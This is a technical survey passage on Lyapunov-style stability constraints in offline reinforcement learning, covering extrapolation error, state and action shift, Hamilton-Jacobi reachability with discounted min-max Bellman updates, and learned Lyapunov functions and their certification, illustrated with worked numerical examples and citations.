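# Lyapunov-style stability constraints in offline reinforcement learning

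## Offline learning, distribution shift and Lyapunov functions

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of recorded transitions, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a robot's logged movements, without any new interaction with the system during training. The controller can perform well in situations the data covers and fail badly in others, and its own actions may lead the system into situations the data doesn't cover. A Lyapunov-style stability constraint limits the controller's actions so that the system stays, for as long as it runs, in situations that resemble the training data. Since the nineteenth century, control theorists have studied the similar problem of proving that a system that starts near a resting point will stay near it forever. The standard tool for that proof is a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

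### States, actions and the Bellman update

Reinforcement learning deals with systems that change in discrete steps. The state s describes the system at one moment, for instance the position and speed of a cart. The action a is what the controller does in that state, and the dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, s' = f(s,a). This rule is deterministic, but much of the literature uses stochastic dynamics, which give a probability for each possible next state.

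A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each step earns a numerical reward r(s,a), and the aim is to find the policy with the largest return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the whole run. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and smaller values give later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

Many algorithms work through a value function Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. They start from a guess and improve it with the Bellman update:

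Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ × (the largest Q(s',a') over all actions a')

If the reward is 2, γ is 0.9 and the two actions available in the next state have estimated values of 10 and 6, the new estimate is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Computing one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

When γ is below 1, the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer together. It therefore leaves exactly one function unchanged, called its fixed point. For the update that evaluates a single fixed policy, Jiang and Xie (2025) show in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that the largest error after n rounds is at most γⁿ times the largest initial error. With γ = 0.9, at most about 0.5% of the initial error remains after fifty rounds. The contraction argument does not apply at γ = 1.

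### Learning from a fixed log

Offline reinforcement learning was formerly called "batch" reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) set out the problem in a long tutorial, after which the present name became standard. The learner receives a set of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. These transitions come from a behaviour policy, which may be unknown and may be a mixture of several policies. The learned policy is used on the real system only after training ends. In medicine this may be the only acceptable arrangement, because nobody would let a half-trained policy treat patients, while records of past treatment already exist.

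Offline reinforcement learning uses a value function to improve on the behaviour policy rather than just copy it. This requires estimating what would have happened under other actions. The Bellman update relies on such estimates because it takes a maximum over all actions in the next state, including those that never appear in the log for that state.

Suppose the log contains two actions in state s', with correct values of 5 and 4. A third action never appears, and the value function gives it 20 although its true value is 0. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the update gives the preceding state a value of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 instead of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. One step further back, again with a reward of 1, the result is 18.1 instead of 5.95. No transition in the log corrects the 20, so the error remains and spreads to states where every recorded action had an accurate value.

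The value estimate for an unseen action can be wrong for many reasons. In the simplest case, a table with one entry per state and action, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the error to the random number that filled the entry before training. A neural network produces an output for every input, and nothing in the data corrects its output for an unseen action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), who named the phenomenon "extrapolation error" in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observed that maximisation turns even unbiased errors into a persistent overestimate. If the value estimates for two unseen actions are wrong by +3 and −3, the maximum tends to pick the one with the +3 error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains that the maximum selects the optimistic error and bootstrapping passes it backward.

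An agent that learns online can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, seeing the poor result and lowering the estimate. An offline agent cannot do this because it does not try actions during training.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm that pairs a value network with a policy network, on three kinds of log: varied data from a noisy agent's entire training run, data that a second agent was collecting and learning from at the same time, and a million transitions from a trained expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did markedly worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The shared log gives the strongest evidence, because both agents learned from identical transitions with the same algorithm and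 the offline one still did worse in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent soon moved to actions the expert had never taken, because it estimated their values to be higher.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, found a similar gap on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Actual returns were negative while the learned values were enormous and positive, and a larger dataset did not close the gap. They also gave a bound on how the error builds up. After each round, the error at a state and action is at most the new fitting error there plus γ times the previous round's largest error over the actions in the next state. A large error on one action can therefore make the bound large, however accurate the values of the other actions are.

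Levine and colleagues note that ordinary methods can still work reasonably well on some datasets. A log of uniformly random actions, for example, covers every action in the states it includes. But most real logs come from people or programs that usually take the same few actions in a given state, so the maximum is taken over many actions that the log doesn't contain.

### Action shift and state shift

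Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that occur when the learned policy runs. It has two parts, which need different remedies. Action shift means taking an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, such as turning the wheel sharply in the middle of a lane where every recorded driver went straight. State shift means reaching an unfamiliar state, such as the roadside, where no recorded driver went.

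The inflated values described above come from action shift. Levine and colleagues point out that ordinary offline training never evaluates the value function at a state outside the log, because the next state s' in each update is a recorded one and only the action a' can be new. State shift therefore does no harm during training, but it appears once the policy runs and the learner can no longer correct anything.

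A policy that improves on the behaviour policy has to act differently, so there will "necessarily be a distribution shift" between the states the two policies visit (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Small errors can also compound during a run.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) used six simulated tasks to measure how much state shift matters once a method has dealt with action shift. They trained policies offline, let them continue learning online, and compared the policies' actions with those of a near-optimal expert on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited. In many of the tasks, the online training reduced the error only on the visited states. The error on those states was also the best predictor of performance. These results suggest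 that offline methods already choose good actions in familiar states and are limited by the unfamiliar states they reach, which "very few methods explicitly control".

The evidence comes from simulated benchmarks with one family of algorithm, but later work is consistent with it. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still list unfamiliar states at deployment as a practical bottleneck. Their definitions also show why rules about actions cannot fully solve the problem. They define a state's behavioural support as the set of actions that appear in the data for that state with more than some small probability. If the state is not in the data, this set is empty, so a controller restricted to supported actions has none available.

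Park and colleagues recommend using broader data or adjusting the policy while it runs. Ni and colleagues would go further and train policies that can explore and correct themselves after deployment, because a policy that rules out every unfamiliar action may permanently exclude good ones. Both proposals are meant to improve the controller's behaviour in the unfamiliar states it will reach, whereas a stability constraint is meant to keep it from reaching them.

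### Equilibria, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

An equilibrium is a state in which the system can remain. For a system without a controller, s' = f(s), it is a state that f maps to itself. The equilibrium is stable if, for any distance, however small, every trajectory that starts close enough to it stays within that distance forever.

Checking stability directly would mean following infinitely many runs for infinitely many steps. With a Lyapunov function, it is enough to check a condition on single steps. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines a Lyapunov function as a continuous function of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and never larger after a step than before it. If such a function exists, the equilibrium is stable. If the function also strictly decreases at every step that starts away from the equilibrium,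 runs that start near enough converge to it.

Take the damped system s' = 0.5s, which halves its distance from zero at each step, and the function W(s) = s². Its level set at k is the set of all states with W(s) ≤ k, here the interval from −√k to √k. Three lines show that no run ever leaves it:

1. W(s') = (0.5s)² = 0.25s² ≤ s² = W(s), so W does not rise in any step.
2. If W(s₀) ≤ k at the start, then W(s₁) ≤ W(s₀) ≤ k after one step.
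3. The same reasoning applies from s₁, then from s₂ and so on, so W(sₜ) ≤ k at every later time t.

A run from s = 2 passes through 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and W goes from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.0625.

When a controller chooses the actions, each state needs only one action that keeps the function from rising. In the system s' = 2s + a, the state doubles its distance from zero at each step if a = 0, so s² is not a Lyapunov function. The action a = −1.5s turns the system back into s' = 0.5s, for which s² is a Lyapunov function. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) gives the general definitions. In a controlled system, a state is an equilibrium if some action keeps the system there. A control Lyapunov function is continuous, is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and grows without limit far from the equilibrium; in every state, at least one action must lead to a next state where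 the function is no higher. A set of states is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some choice of actions keeps the system inside the set forever. Every level set of a control Lyapunov function is control-invariant, because from each state in the set some action keeps the function from rising.

When actions are limited, the controller can't recover from some states. Suppose a must lie between −1 and 1 in the same system. From s = 1, the action −1 leads back to 1, so the controller can hold its position. From s = 1.1, the strongest correction leads to 1.2, and repeating it leads to 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. The interval from −1 to 1 is control-invariant, and the controller can't return to it from any state outside, even though nothing looks wrong yet at s = 1.1.

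In offline learning, the log itself can set such a limit. Suppose it covers every combination of a state between −1.5 and 1.5 with an action between −1 and 1, and that recording stopped whenever the system left that range of states. From s = 1.2, the best action in the log leads to 1.4, which is still inside the data, but the next step ends at 1.8 or beyond, which is outside it. A check on whether the current state and action resemble the log would pass both steps.

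Unlike this check, a control Lyapunov function looks ahead, but Kang and colleagues observe that classical stability concerns fixed points of the system and has no connection with any data. The three-line argument allows such a connection, because it requires only a function that can be kept from rising and does not use the equilibrium or the function's zero there. Those conditions make a low value mean "close to the resting point". Some condition of this kind is needed, since a constant function never rises either, yet does not confine the system. For offline learning, a low value would have to mean "well covered by the data, now and at every later step", and Kang and colleagues built this property into their Lyapunov density models. The question for the whole subject is thus whether the training data can serve the purpose that the equilibrium serves in stability theory, when the function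 itself has to come from the same limited log.

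## Worst-case value functions and the min-max Bellman update in control theory (to 2019)

Control theory already has a way to compute functions that account for future states, although engineers developed it for physical safety rules rather than for training data. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the states from which a controller can obey such a rule forever, such as those from which an aircraft can still avoid the ground. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, lists among its strengths that it works for general nonlinear dynamics and bounded disturbances. In continuous time, the method solves the partial differential equation it is named after. In discrete time, the equation becomes an update that resembles the Bellman update but takes the larger of two numbers instead of adding them.

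### The worst point on a trajectory

The method starts from a constraint function h(s), which is positive where the state breaks the safety rule and at most zero elsewhere. A common choice is the signed distance to the forbidden region, so a robot two metres short of a wall has h = −2. In the earlier system s' = 2s + a, with actions between −1 and 1, if the state must stay between −1.5 and 1.5, then h(s) = |s| − 1.5. At s = 1.1, h = −0.4, although the controller can no longer prevent a failure from there.

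The worst-case value V(s) is the largest penalty along the whole trajectory when the controller acts to make it as small as possible:

V(s) = min over policies of [max over t ≥ 0 of h(sₜ)], starting from s₀ = s

If V(s) is at most zero, some policy never breaks the rule. If V(s) is positive, every policy eventually breaks it, and V(s) is the smallest violation the controller can achieve. The states with V(s) ≤ 0 form the feasible region, which control theorists also call the viability kernel.

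The definition covers infinitely many steps, but a short derivation reduces it to one:

1. The largest penalty of the run is either the first one or the largest later one, so it equals max{h(s), max over t ≥ 1 of h(sₜ)}.
2. The first penalty is the same under every policy, so the minimum over policies affects only the second term.
3. After the first action the system is in f(s,a). Because the dynamics do not change over time, the best achievable result from there is V(f(s,a)), and the controller picks the action that makes this smallest.

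The result is the min-max Bellman equation:

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(f(s,a))}

The min-max Bellman update computes the right-hand side from the current estimate of V and stores the result as the new estimate. Starting from V = h, each round takes one more step into account. At s = 1.1 the best action is always −1, and the estimate goes from −0.4 to −0.3, −0.1 and 0.3, which are the penalties at 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8. After three rounds the estimate has the right sign. With more rounds it would grow without limit as the state moves further out, which is one reason to cap h. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) clips h between −L and L for some constant L. For states between −1 and 1, the controller can always avoid moving further out, so V(s) = h(s). The feasible region is therefore the interval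 from −1 to 1, the control-invariant set found earlier by hand.

The equation also ensures that some action always leads to a state where V is no higher, which is the property that makes Lyapunov functions useful. This follows because V(s) is at least as large as the smallest V(f(s,a)), and it makes every level set of V control-invariant. V(s) is also at least h(s) everywhere, so a state with V(s) ≤ k has a penalty of at most k now, and suitable actions keep the penalty at or below k at every later step. The constraint function h plays the role that the equilibrium plays in stability theory. Lyapunov density models use the same construction with unfamiliarity in place of h.

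The classical method also allows for a disturbance d, such as wind, that pushes the system toward failure. The second term becomes min over a of max over d of V(f(s,a,d)), and a state is feasible only if the controller can avoid failure under the worst disturbance at every step. Most methods that learn V without a model of the dynamics omit the disturbance, according to the classification in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024).

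### Worst cases and sums of costs

Reinforcement learning usually handles safety by summing costs over time. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner maximises the return while keeping the expected discounted sum of costs below a threshold. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, call payoffs that add up over time "unsuitable for reasoning about safety".

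Suppose one run has a penalty of h = −1 for 99 steps and h = +1 on the single step where it crashes, while another has h = −0.5 for all 100 steps. The penalties sum to −98 and −50, so the run with the crash looks better. The maximum penalties are +1 and −0.5, so comparing them correctly ranks the run with the crash as worse.

Assigning zero cost to safe steps removes this particular error. But a violation of 10 then adds as much to the total as ten violations of 1, and averaging over runs dilutes it further. If one run in a hundred contains a violation of 10, the average cost before discounting is 0.1, which satisfies any threshold above that. Ganai and colleagues object that a positive threshold tolerates some violations by design, and that choosing it takes tuning or prior familiarity with the task. Their objection doesn't apply to a threshold of zero, which forbids every violation, just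 as V(s) ≤ 0 does. The maximum, however, ignores how long a violation lasts, so a robot that presses against a fence for an hour gets the same value as one that bumps it once with the same force.

Random dynamics need separate treatment. Suppose an action leads to a state with V = −1 nine times in ten and otherwise to a state with V = +1. The average is −0.8, which is negative despite a 10% chance of failure. Ganai and colleagues describe a version for random dynamics that averages over the possible next states and replaces h with an indicator equal to 1 where the state breaks the rule and 0 elsewhere. Its value is the probability of ever breaking the rule, which is 0.1 in this example.

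### Why the update has many solutions

The traditional computation stores V on a grid of states and updates every point. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, and one with six needs a trillion. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous state variables, and Ganai and colleagues put it at six.

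Reinforcement learning can replace the grid with a neural network fitted to sampled transitions. However, its convergence proofs rely on the update being a contraction, and the min-max update isn't one. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads back to the same state, and h = −1 there. The system stays safe and h never changes, so the true value is −1. But the equation becomes V = max{−1, V}, which every V ≥ −1 solves. Repeating the update leaves an estimate of 5 at 5 and an estimate of 0 at 0, so the gap between them never shrinks as it would under a contraction.

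Akametalu and colleagues show that the same thing can happen on a whole grid. In the present notation, which reverses their signs, any constant function above the largest h solves the equation. The grid computation gets the right answer only because it starts from V = h and rises to the true value from below. A network that starts from random numbers is not guaranteed to reach the true value.

The wrong solutions can only overestimate V. Let W be any solution, and consider the run from a state s that always takes the action with the lowest next value of W. W never rises along this run and is at least h in every state, so W(s) is at least the largest penalty on the run, which is at least V(s). A wrong solution can therefore make a safe state look unsafe, but not the reverse. Discounting removes these solutions but introduces an error in the opposite direction.

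### The discounted update of 2019

Akametalu and colleagues had introduced a discounted form in 2018. They shift the penalty up by L, so that it is never negative, and multiply it by γ for each step that it lies in the future. Fisac and colleagues proposed a different form the next year, which does not need the constant L:

V(s) = (1−γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a of V(f(s,a))}

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues, in which case the min-max rule applies. With probability 1−γ, the run ends immediately and only the present penalty counts. When γ = 1, the formula reduces to the original equation.

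The update is a contraction for γ below 1. If two value functions V and W differ by at most D in any state, their minimums over the next actions also differ by at most D, because the action that is best under one is at most D worse under the other. Taking the larger of each minimum and h(s) cannot widen the gap. The term (1−γ)h(s) cancels, and multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γD.

If V and W were both fixed points, the update would leave their largest difference D unchanged. Then D would be at most γD, which is possible only if D = 0. There is exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any start. Akametalu and colleagues point out that the solution for one system can therefore serve as the starting guess for a similar one, which is also true of their own discounted form.

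In the looping state, the equation becomes V = −(1−γ) + γ max{−1, V}, and −1 is its only solution. An estimate that starts at 5 now moves toward −1, but with γ = 0.99 its error shrinks by only 1% per round, so it takes 179 rounds to fall below zero.

A learner without a model of the dynamics can apply the same rule to a function of state and action:

Q(s,a) ← (1−γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), min over a' of Q(s',a')}

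Each update needs only one transition and the penalty h(s). Fisac and colleagues compared Q-learning's safety values with analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. According to Ganai and colleagues, the 18-dimensional system was a jumping version of the HalfCheetah robot. For such tasks, Fisac and colleagues used the worst-case value to guide REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy directly.

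Eighteen dimensions is three times what the grid methods can handle, but the guarantee does not fully apply. The contraction proof assumes exact updates in every state, which a neural network does not perform, and no grid solution is available for comparison at that size. The method also collects its own data during training. With a fixed dataset, extrapolation error would make the minimum over a' too low, a problem that work on offline feasible regions began to address in 2024.

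### The price of discounting

Suppose a crash is unavoidable n steps ahead, with h = −1 until then and h = +1 from the crash onward. The true worst-case value is +1, whatever n is. The discounted value follows by working backward from the crash:

1. At the crash, V = (1−γ) + γ = 1.
2. One step earlier, V = −(1−γ) + γ × 1 = 2γ − 1.
3. Two steps earlier, V = −(1−γ) + γ(2γ − 1) = 2γ² − 1.
4. Each further step back multiplies V + 1 by γ, so n steps before the crash V = 2γⁿ − 1.

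With γ = 0.99, V is about 0.01 at n = 68 and −0.0003 at n = 69, so its sign classifies a state as safe even when a crash is certain 69 steps later. If the controller acts 50 times a second, V gives less than 1.4 seconds' warning. The 2018 form with L = 1 gives the same numbers here, because the two forms agree whenever h takes only two values, one for safe states and one for failures.

A larger γ extends the warning but slows convergence in proportion:

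| γ | Steps before the crash at which V first turns negative | Rounds that guarantee an error below 1% of the initial one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 46,050 |

*λ-Reachability* (2026) describes one remedy, raising γ gradually to 1 during training. The fixed point approaches the true value as γ approaches 1. But if training stops at any γ below 1, a crash far enough ahead still gets a negative value.

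How much this matters depends on the system. The discount is harmless in the doubling system s' = 2s + a, because states just outside the feasible region move away so fast that only those within about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the boundary are 69 or more steps from failure. It matters more for a boat without an engine that drifts 0.01 per step toward a weir at 1.5, again with h = −1 before the weir and +1 beyond it. With γ = 0.99, every position up to 0.82 gets a negative value, although no position is safe.

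Discounting also makes the feasible region depend on the magnitude of h. Without discounting, only the sign of h matters, so a designer can choose the magnitudes freely. With discounting, if h is −m before the crash and +p from the crash onward, a state n steps before the crash has value V = (m + p)γⁿ − m. At γ = 0.99 and m = p = 1, V is negative, and the state looks safe, when the crash is at least 69 steps away. Raising the crash penalty p to 9 increases this threshold to 230 steps. Raising the safety margin m to 9 instead reduces it to 11, so a state far from any obstacle can look safe shortly before an unavoidable crash.

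Discounting can even lead the controller to choose an action that ends in a crash. Suppose one action leads to a state with h = −9 for 20 steps and then a crash with h = +1, while another leads to a state where h stays at −0.5 forever. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values are about −0.82 and −0.5. The controller minimizes the discounted value, so it takes the first action, although the true worst-case values are +1 and −0.5.

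The discounted value is never above the true one, because the formula replaces part of the larger of two numbers with h(s), which is at most that number. The region with V ≤ 0 therefore contains the whole feasible region and possibly some states from which failure is certain. Hsu and colleagues show that the error is on the cautious side when the controller must also reach a target. For any γ below 1, their discounted solution then includes only states from which the controller can succeed. This is because a run that ends early counts as a failure if the controller has not reached the target, whereas in a pure safety problem a run that ends before the crash counts as safe.

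Researchers still use the 2019 update. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac, use it in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to estimate a policy's safety and identify the safe set in the limit as γ approaches 1. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues object in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) that some discounted formulations achieved contraction by changing what the value means for reachability. The discounted update for training Lyapunov density models has the same problem, and several corrections appeared in 2026.

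## Learning Lyapunov functions that hold a system at a target state (2017 to 2026)

A worst-case value function shows how to avoid failure, but not how to reach a particular state. A Lyapunov function that strictly decreases guides the system to a target state, at least in runs that start close enough to it. Such a function is hard to find for a complicated system, and engineers often start from a physical quantity such as energy. Several methods published since 2017 instead learn the function from data. Most of them collect new data during training, and none is designed to keep the system in familiar states, but their difficulties also affect any Lyapunov function learned from a fixed log.

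### The value function as a candidate

Reinforcement learning computes a value function that has some of the properties of a Lyapunov function. Let l(s) be a cost that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and let V(s) be the total cost of following a given policy from s. If the policy holds the system at the target, V is zero there and positive elsewhere. Without discounting, V(s) = l(s) + V(s'), where s' is the next state, so each step lowers V by exactly the cost of that step. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses this argument to obtain a Lyapunov function for its experiments.

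The argument leaves out the discount factor, although the experiments use one. With discounting, V(s) = l(s) + γV(s'), and the change over one step is

V(s') − V(s) = (1−γ)V(s') − l(s)

V therefore falls only where l(s) is greater than (1−γ)V(s'). With γ = 0.99, l(s) = 1 and V(s') = 150, V(s) is 1 + 0.99 × 150 = 149.5, so V rises by 0.5. The term (1−γ)V(s') is a weighted average of all later costs, so V rises whenever the present cost is below that average. This can happen even under a good policy, for example when a pendulum with a weak motor must swing back and forth before it can reach the upright position.

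Discounting can also make the optimal policy unstable. In *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) take an example from earlier control research, the system s' = 2s + a, here without limits on the action and with cost s² + a². The optimal policy brings the state to zero only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.25, it lets the state grow by about 22% per step, because later costs count too little to justify a stronger correction now. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that small discount factors favour policies that optimise only a few steps ahead.

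Proving stability with a standard test requires an even larger γ. The test adds a quadratic term to V and checks a set of matrix inequalities, and it certifies this system only for γ above 0.809. It is conservative here because V is a multiple of s² and therefore decreases whenever the state shrinks.

Long and colleagues relax the decrease condition so that only a weighted average of V over the next few steps must be below its current value. If V goes from 10 to 12 and then to 6, it fails the one-step condition but passes a two-step condition with equal weights, because the average of 12 and 6 is 9. Using two steps lowers the certified threshold from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. For nonlinear systems, they add a neural-network correction to the value function of a finished policy and train the correction on simulated runs of that policy. The relaxed condition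 held at all 10,000 test states of a pendulum and all 1,000,000 test states of a cart that balances a pole.

The relaxed condition still guarantees convergence, but its level sets no longer confine the system. In the run from 10 to 12 to 6, the system leaves the level set at 10 before it returns. This is harmless if the system only needs to reach the target state. But if the level set marked the edge of the training data, the controller would have to act for one step outside that data.

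### What sampled checks leave open

A network can also learn a Lyapunov function W without a value function. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) adapts a loss that Ya-Chien Chang and Sicun Gao used in 2021. The original loss penalises negative values of W, any increase in W over a sampled transition, and any nonzero value at the target. A function that is zero everywhere incurs no penalty, but it does not show that the system is stable. Gill and Constantiescu rule this function out by requiring W to fall at a minimum rate.

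Even a well-trained W may rise between the sampled states, and a test that misses only a few states can miss a serious failure. For example, a controller might gradually bring every state below 1 to the target at 0, but every state above 1 to 2, where the system also stops. W could be 0 at the target, rise to 1 at s = 1, fall to 0.5 at s = 2 and rise again beyond that. W then decreases on every step except at exactly 1 and 2, where the system does not move. Random test states will almost certainly miss both points, so the controller passes the test even though every run that starts above 1 ends in the wrong place. Requiring a minimum rate of decrease reveals the problem, because steps close to 2 are too small to meet it.

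Berkenkamp and colleagues close the gaps between test states by limiting how abruptly the system can behave. They assume a rough model of the dynamics with an unknown error, and estimate the error with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a margin of uncertainty. The check then works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the states, so that no state is further than τ from a grid point.
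2. At each grid point, compute the highest plausible value of W after one step, given the uncertainty of the model.
3. Require this value to be below the present one by more than Lτ, where L bounds how quickly the change in W can vary from one state to another.

If L = 3 and τ = 0.01, W must fall by more than 0.03 at each grid point, which ensures that it also falls at every state in between. If all grid points in a level set meet this condition, the level set lies, with high probability, within the region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the system converges to the target. Very close to the target, W may be less than 0.03 and so unable to fall by the required amount, so a practical check has to exclude a small neighbourhood around the target. Long and colleagues also exclude such a neighbourhood, because learned policies often settle near the target rather than exactly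 on it.

The full method starts with a policy that stabilises a small region. It repeatedly takes a measurement at the point where the model is most uncertain, among those from which the controller can still recover, then refits the model and tries to enlarge the region. On a simulated pendulum, with an initial model that had too low a mass and no friction, 50 measurements enlarged the certified region and the pendulum never fell. To learn faster, Berkenkamp and colleagues used narrower uncertainty margins than their theorem requires, so the stated confidence applied to each state separately and not to the whole region.

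The method chooses its own measurements, so it is not offline learning. But the certification step needs only the fitted model, which could come from a fixed log. Certification would then limit distribution shift indirectly, because far from the data the uncertainty is wide, the check fails and the certified region ends. This protection requires the uncertainty margins to be correct where there are no data to test them. The grid also becomes impractical with many state variables, as in reachability analysis.

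Formal verification software can also cover all states, by bounding a network's output over whole regions at once. Long and colleagues used it on controllers trained together with their Lyapunov functions, for small systems with known dynamics. For a pendulum, replacing the one-step condition with a three-step condition more than doubled the volume of the certified region, from 42.9 to 89.6. For a simplified drone with six state variables, the volume grew by only a tenth.

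Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, replace the check at every state with a single average. They run a policy for M trajectories of T steps and require the average decrease in W per step to be at least ε plus a small multiple of the squared distance from the target. Their theorem gives a probability of stability that approaches 1 as M and T grow.

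But the theorem's conditions contradict each other, so no set of trajectories can satisfy them all. If W is never above B, it can fall by at most B over a whole trajectory, so T is at most B/ε. The theorem also requires T to be at least a number greater than B/ε, raised to a power above 1. The evidence for the method is therefore its simulated test, in which it steadied a cart and pole that the standard REINFORCE algorithm left oscillating.

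### Recorded transitions certify the wrong policy

The check that Han and colleagues propose also needs trajectories from the policy under test, but an offline learner has only those of the behaviour policy. In the system s' = 2s + a, the behaviour policy a = −1.5s halves the state at each step, so W(s) = s² falls on every recorded transition, for example from 1 to 0.25 when s = 1. A new policy a = −0.5s multiplies the state by 1.5, so W rises from 1 to 2.25 when s = 1. Every transition in the log still satisfies the decrease condition, because the log contains only transitions from the behaviour policy.

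Gill and Constantiescu address this by letting W also depend on the action. For each recorded transition, they compare W(s,a) with W(s',π(s')), where π(s') is the action the current policy would take in the next state. In the example, let W(s,a) = (2s + a)², the square of the next state. On the recorded step from 1 to 0.5, W(s,a) is 0.25. At 0.5 the new policy would choose −0.25, so W(s',π(s')) is 0.75² = 0.5625. W rises, so the new policy fails the condition, and the check needs no trajectories from that policy.

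They added the resulting penalty to two standard algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses transitions from earlier versions of its policy, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains on fresh data from the current one. Of five algorithms tested on a simulated pendulum, the modified SAC earned the highest reward and converged fastest, over ten random seeds and 100,000 training steps. Along simulated runs, its W also violated the decrease condition less often than the functions of two earlier Lyapunov-based methods.

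On a simulated quadrotor drone that had to follow a path, the modified PPO reached about the same reward as Chang and Gao's method but converged sooner, and it slightly outperformed ordinary PPO. Gill and Constantiescu chose PPO for this task because earlier work had found that SAC could not learn to fly the drone. Because PPO trained on its own data, this experiment does not test learning from another policy's data.

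Neither experiment is offline. In the pendulum test, the store of transitions starts empty and grows as the agent acts. This matters because training can remove a violation either by raising W at the recorded state and action or by lowering it at the current policy's action in the next state. If that second action never appears in the log, nothing in the data corrects its low value, and an unstable policy can pass the check. This is extrapolation error again, with values that are too low instead of too high. An agent that keeps interacting will eventually try the action and record what follows.

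The method needs no model of the dynamics, but it does not constrain the policy to stay near recorded states or actions. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that they did not analyse the bias from older data and that the method has no theoretical guarantee of stability.

### Lyapunov functions as cost budgets

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Lyapunov functions for a different purpose: to keep the expected total cost of a run below a limit d₀. If d(s) is the cost of being in state s, their function is zero when the run ends, is at most d₀ at the starting state, and satisfies

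W(s) ≥ d(s) + expected W(s')

Applying the inequality again to W(s') and then to each later state shows that W at the start is at least the expected cost of the whole run. Any policy that satisfies the inequality in every state therefore keeps its expected cost within the limit.

The method builds W from a baseline policy that already respects the limit, spreading that policy's unused budget over the run. For example, suppose the limit is 5, the baseline's expected cost is 2, and a run lasts 30 steps on average. The unused budget is 3, so each step can receive an extra allowance of 0.1. The next policy may take any actions that fit the new budget, and it then becomes the baseline for another round.

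Chow and colleagues tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while crossing few obstacles. With known dynamics, their version of policy iteration stayed within the limit at every obstacle density and achieved good returns. The common alternative, a Lagrangian method that adds a weighted penalty for violations, began to break the limit as obstacles became denser. With unknown dynamics and neural networks, the Lyapunov agents remained safe for the rest of training once they had found a safe policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addresses continuous actions, which the original algorithms could not easily handle.

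W falls because the run uses up its budget, whether or not the system approaches a target. Han and colleagues point out that the method does not address stability. It also assumes every run ends within a bounded time. The neural-network versions reuse old transitions but collect them by acting in the grid, so they are not offline either. They limit a new policy's estimated cost relative to the baseline's. This does not limit distribution shift, because the policy can still take an unfamiliar action if the network underestimates its cost.

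### Contraction policies from a fixed log

An offline learner can test a new policy on a learned model of the dynamics. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* trains such a model together with a Lyapunov function, so that the model is stable by construction. This guarantee applies only to the model, and the real system may be unstable even where the model is stable.

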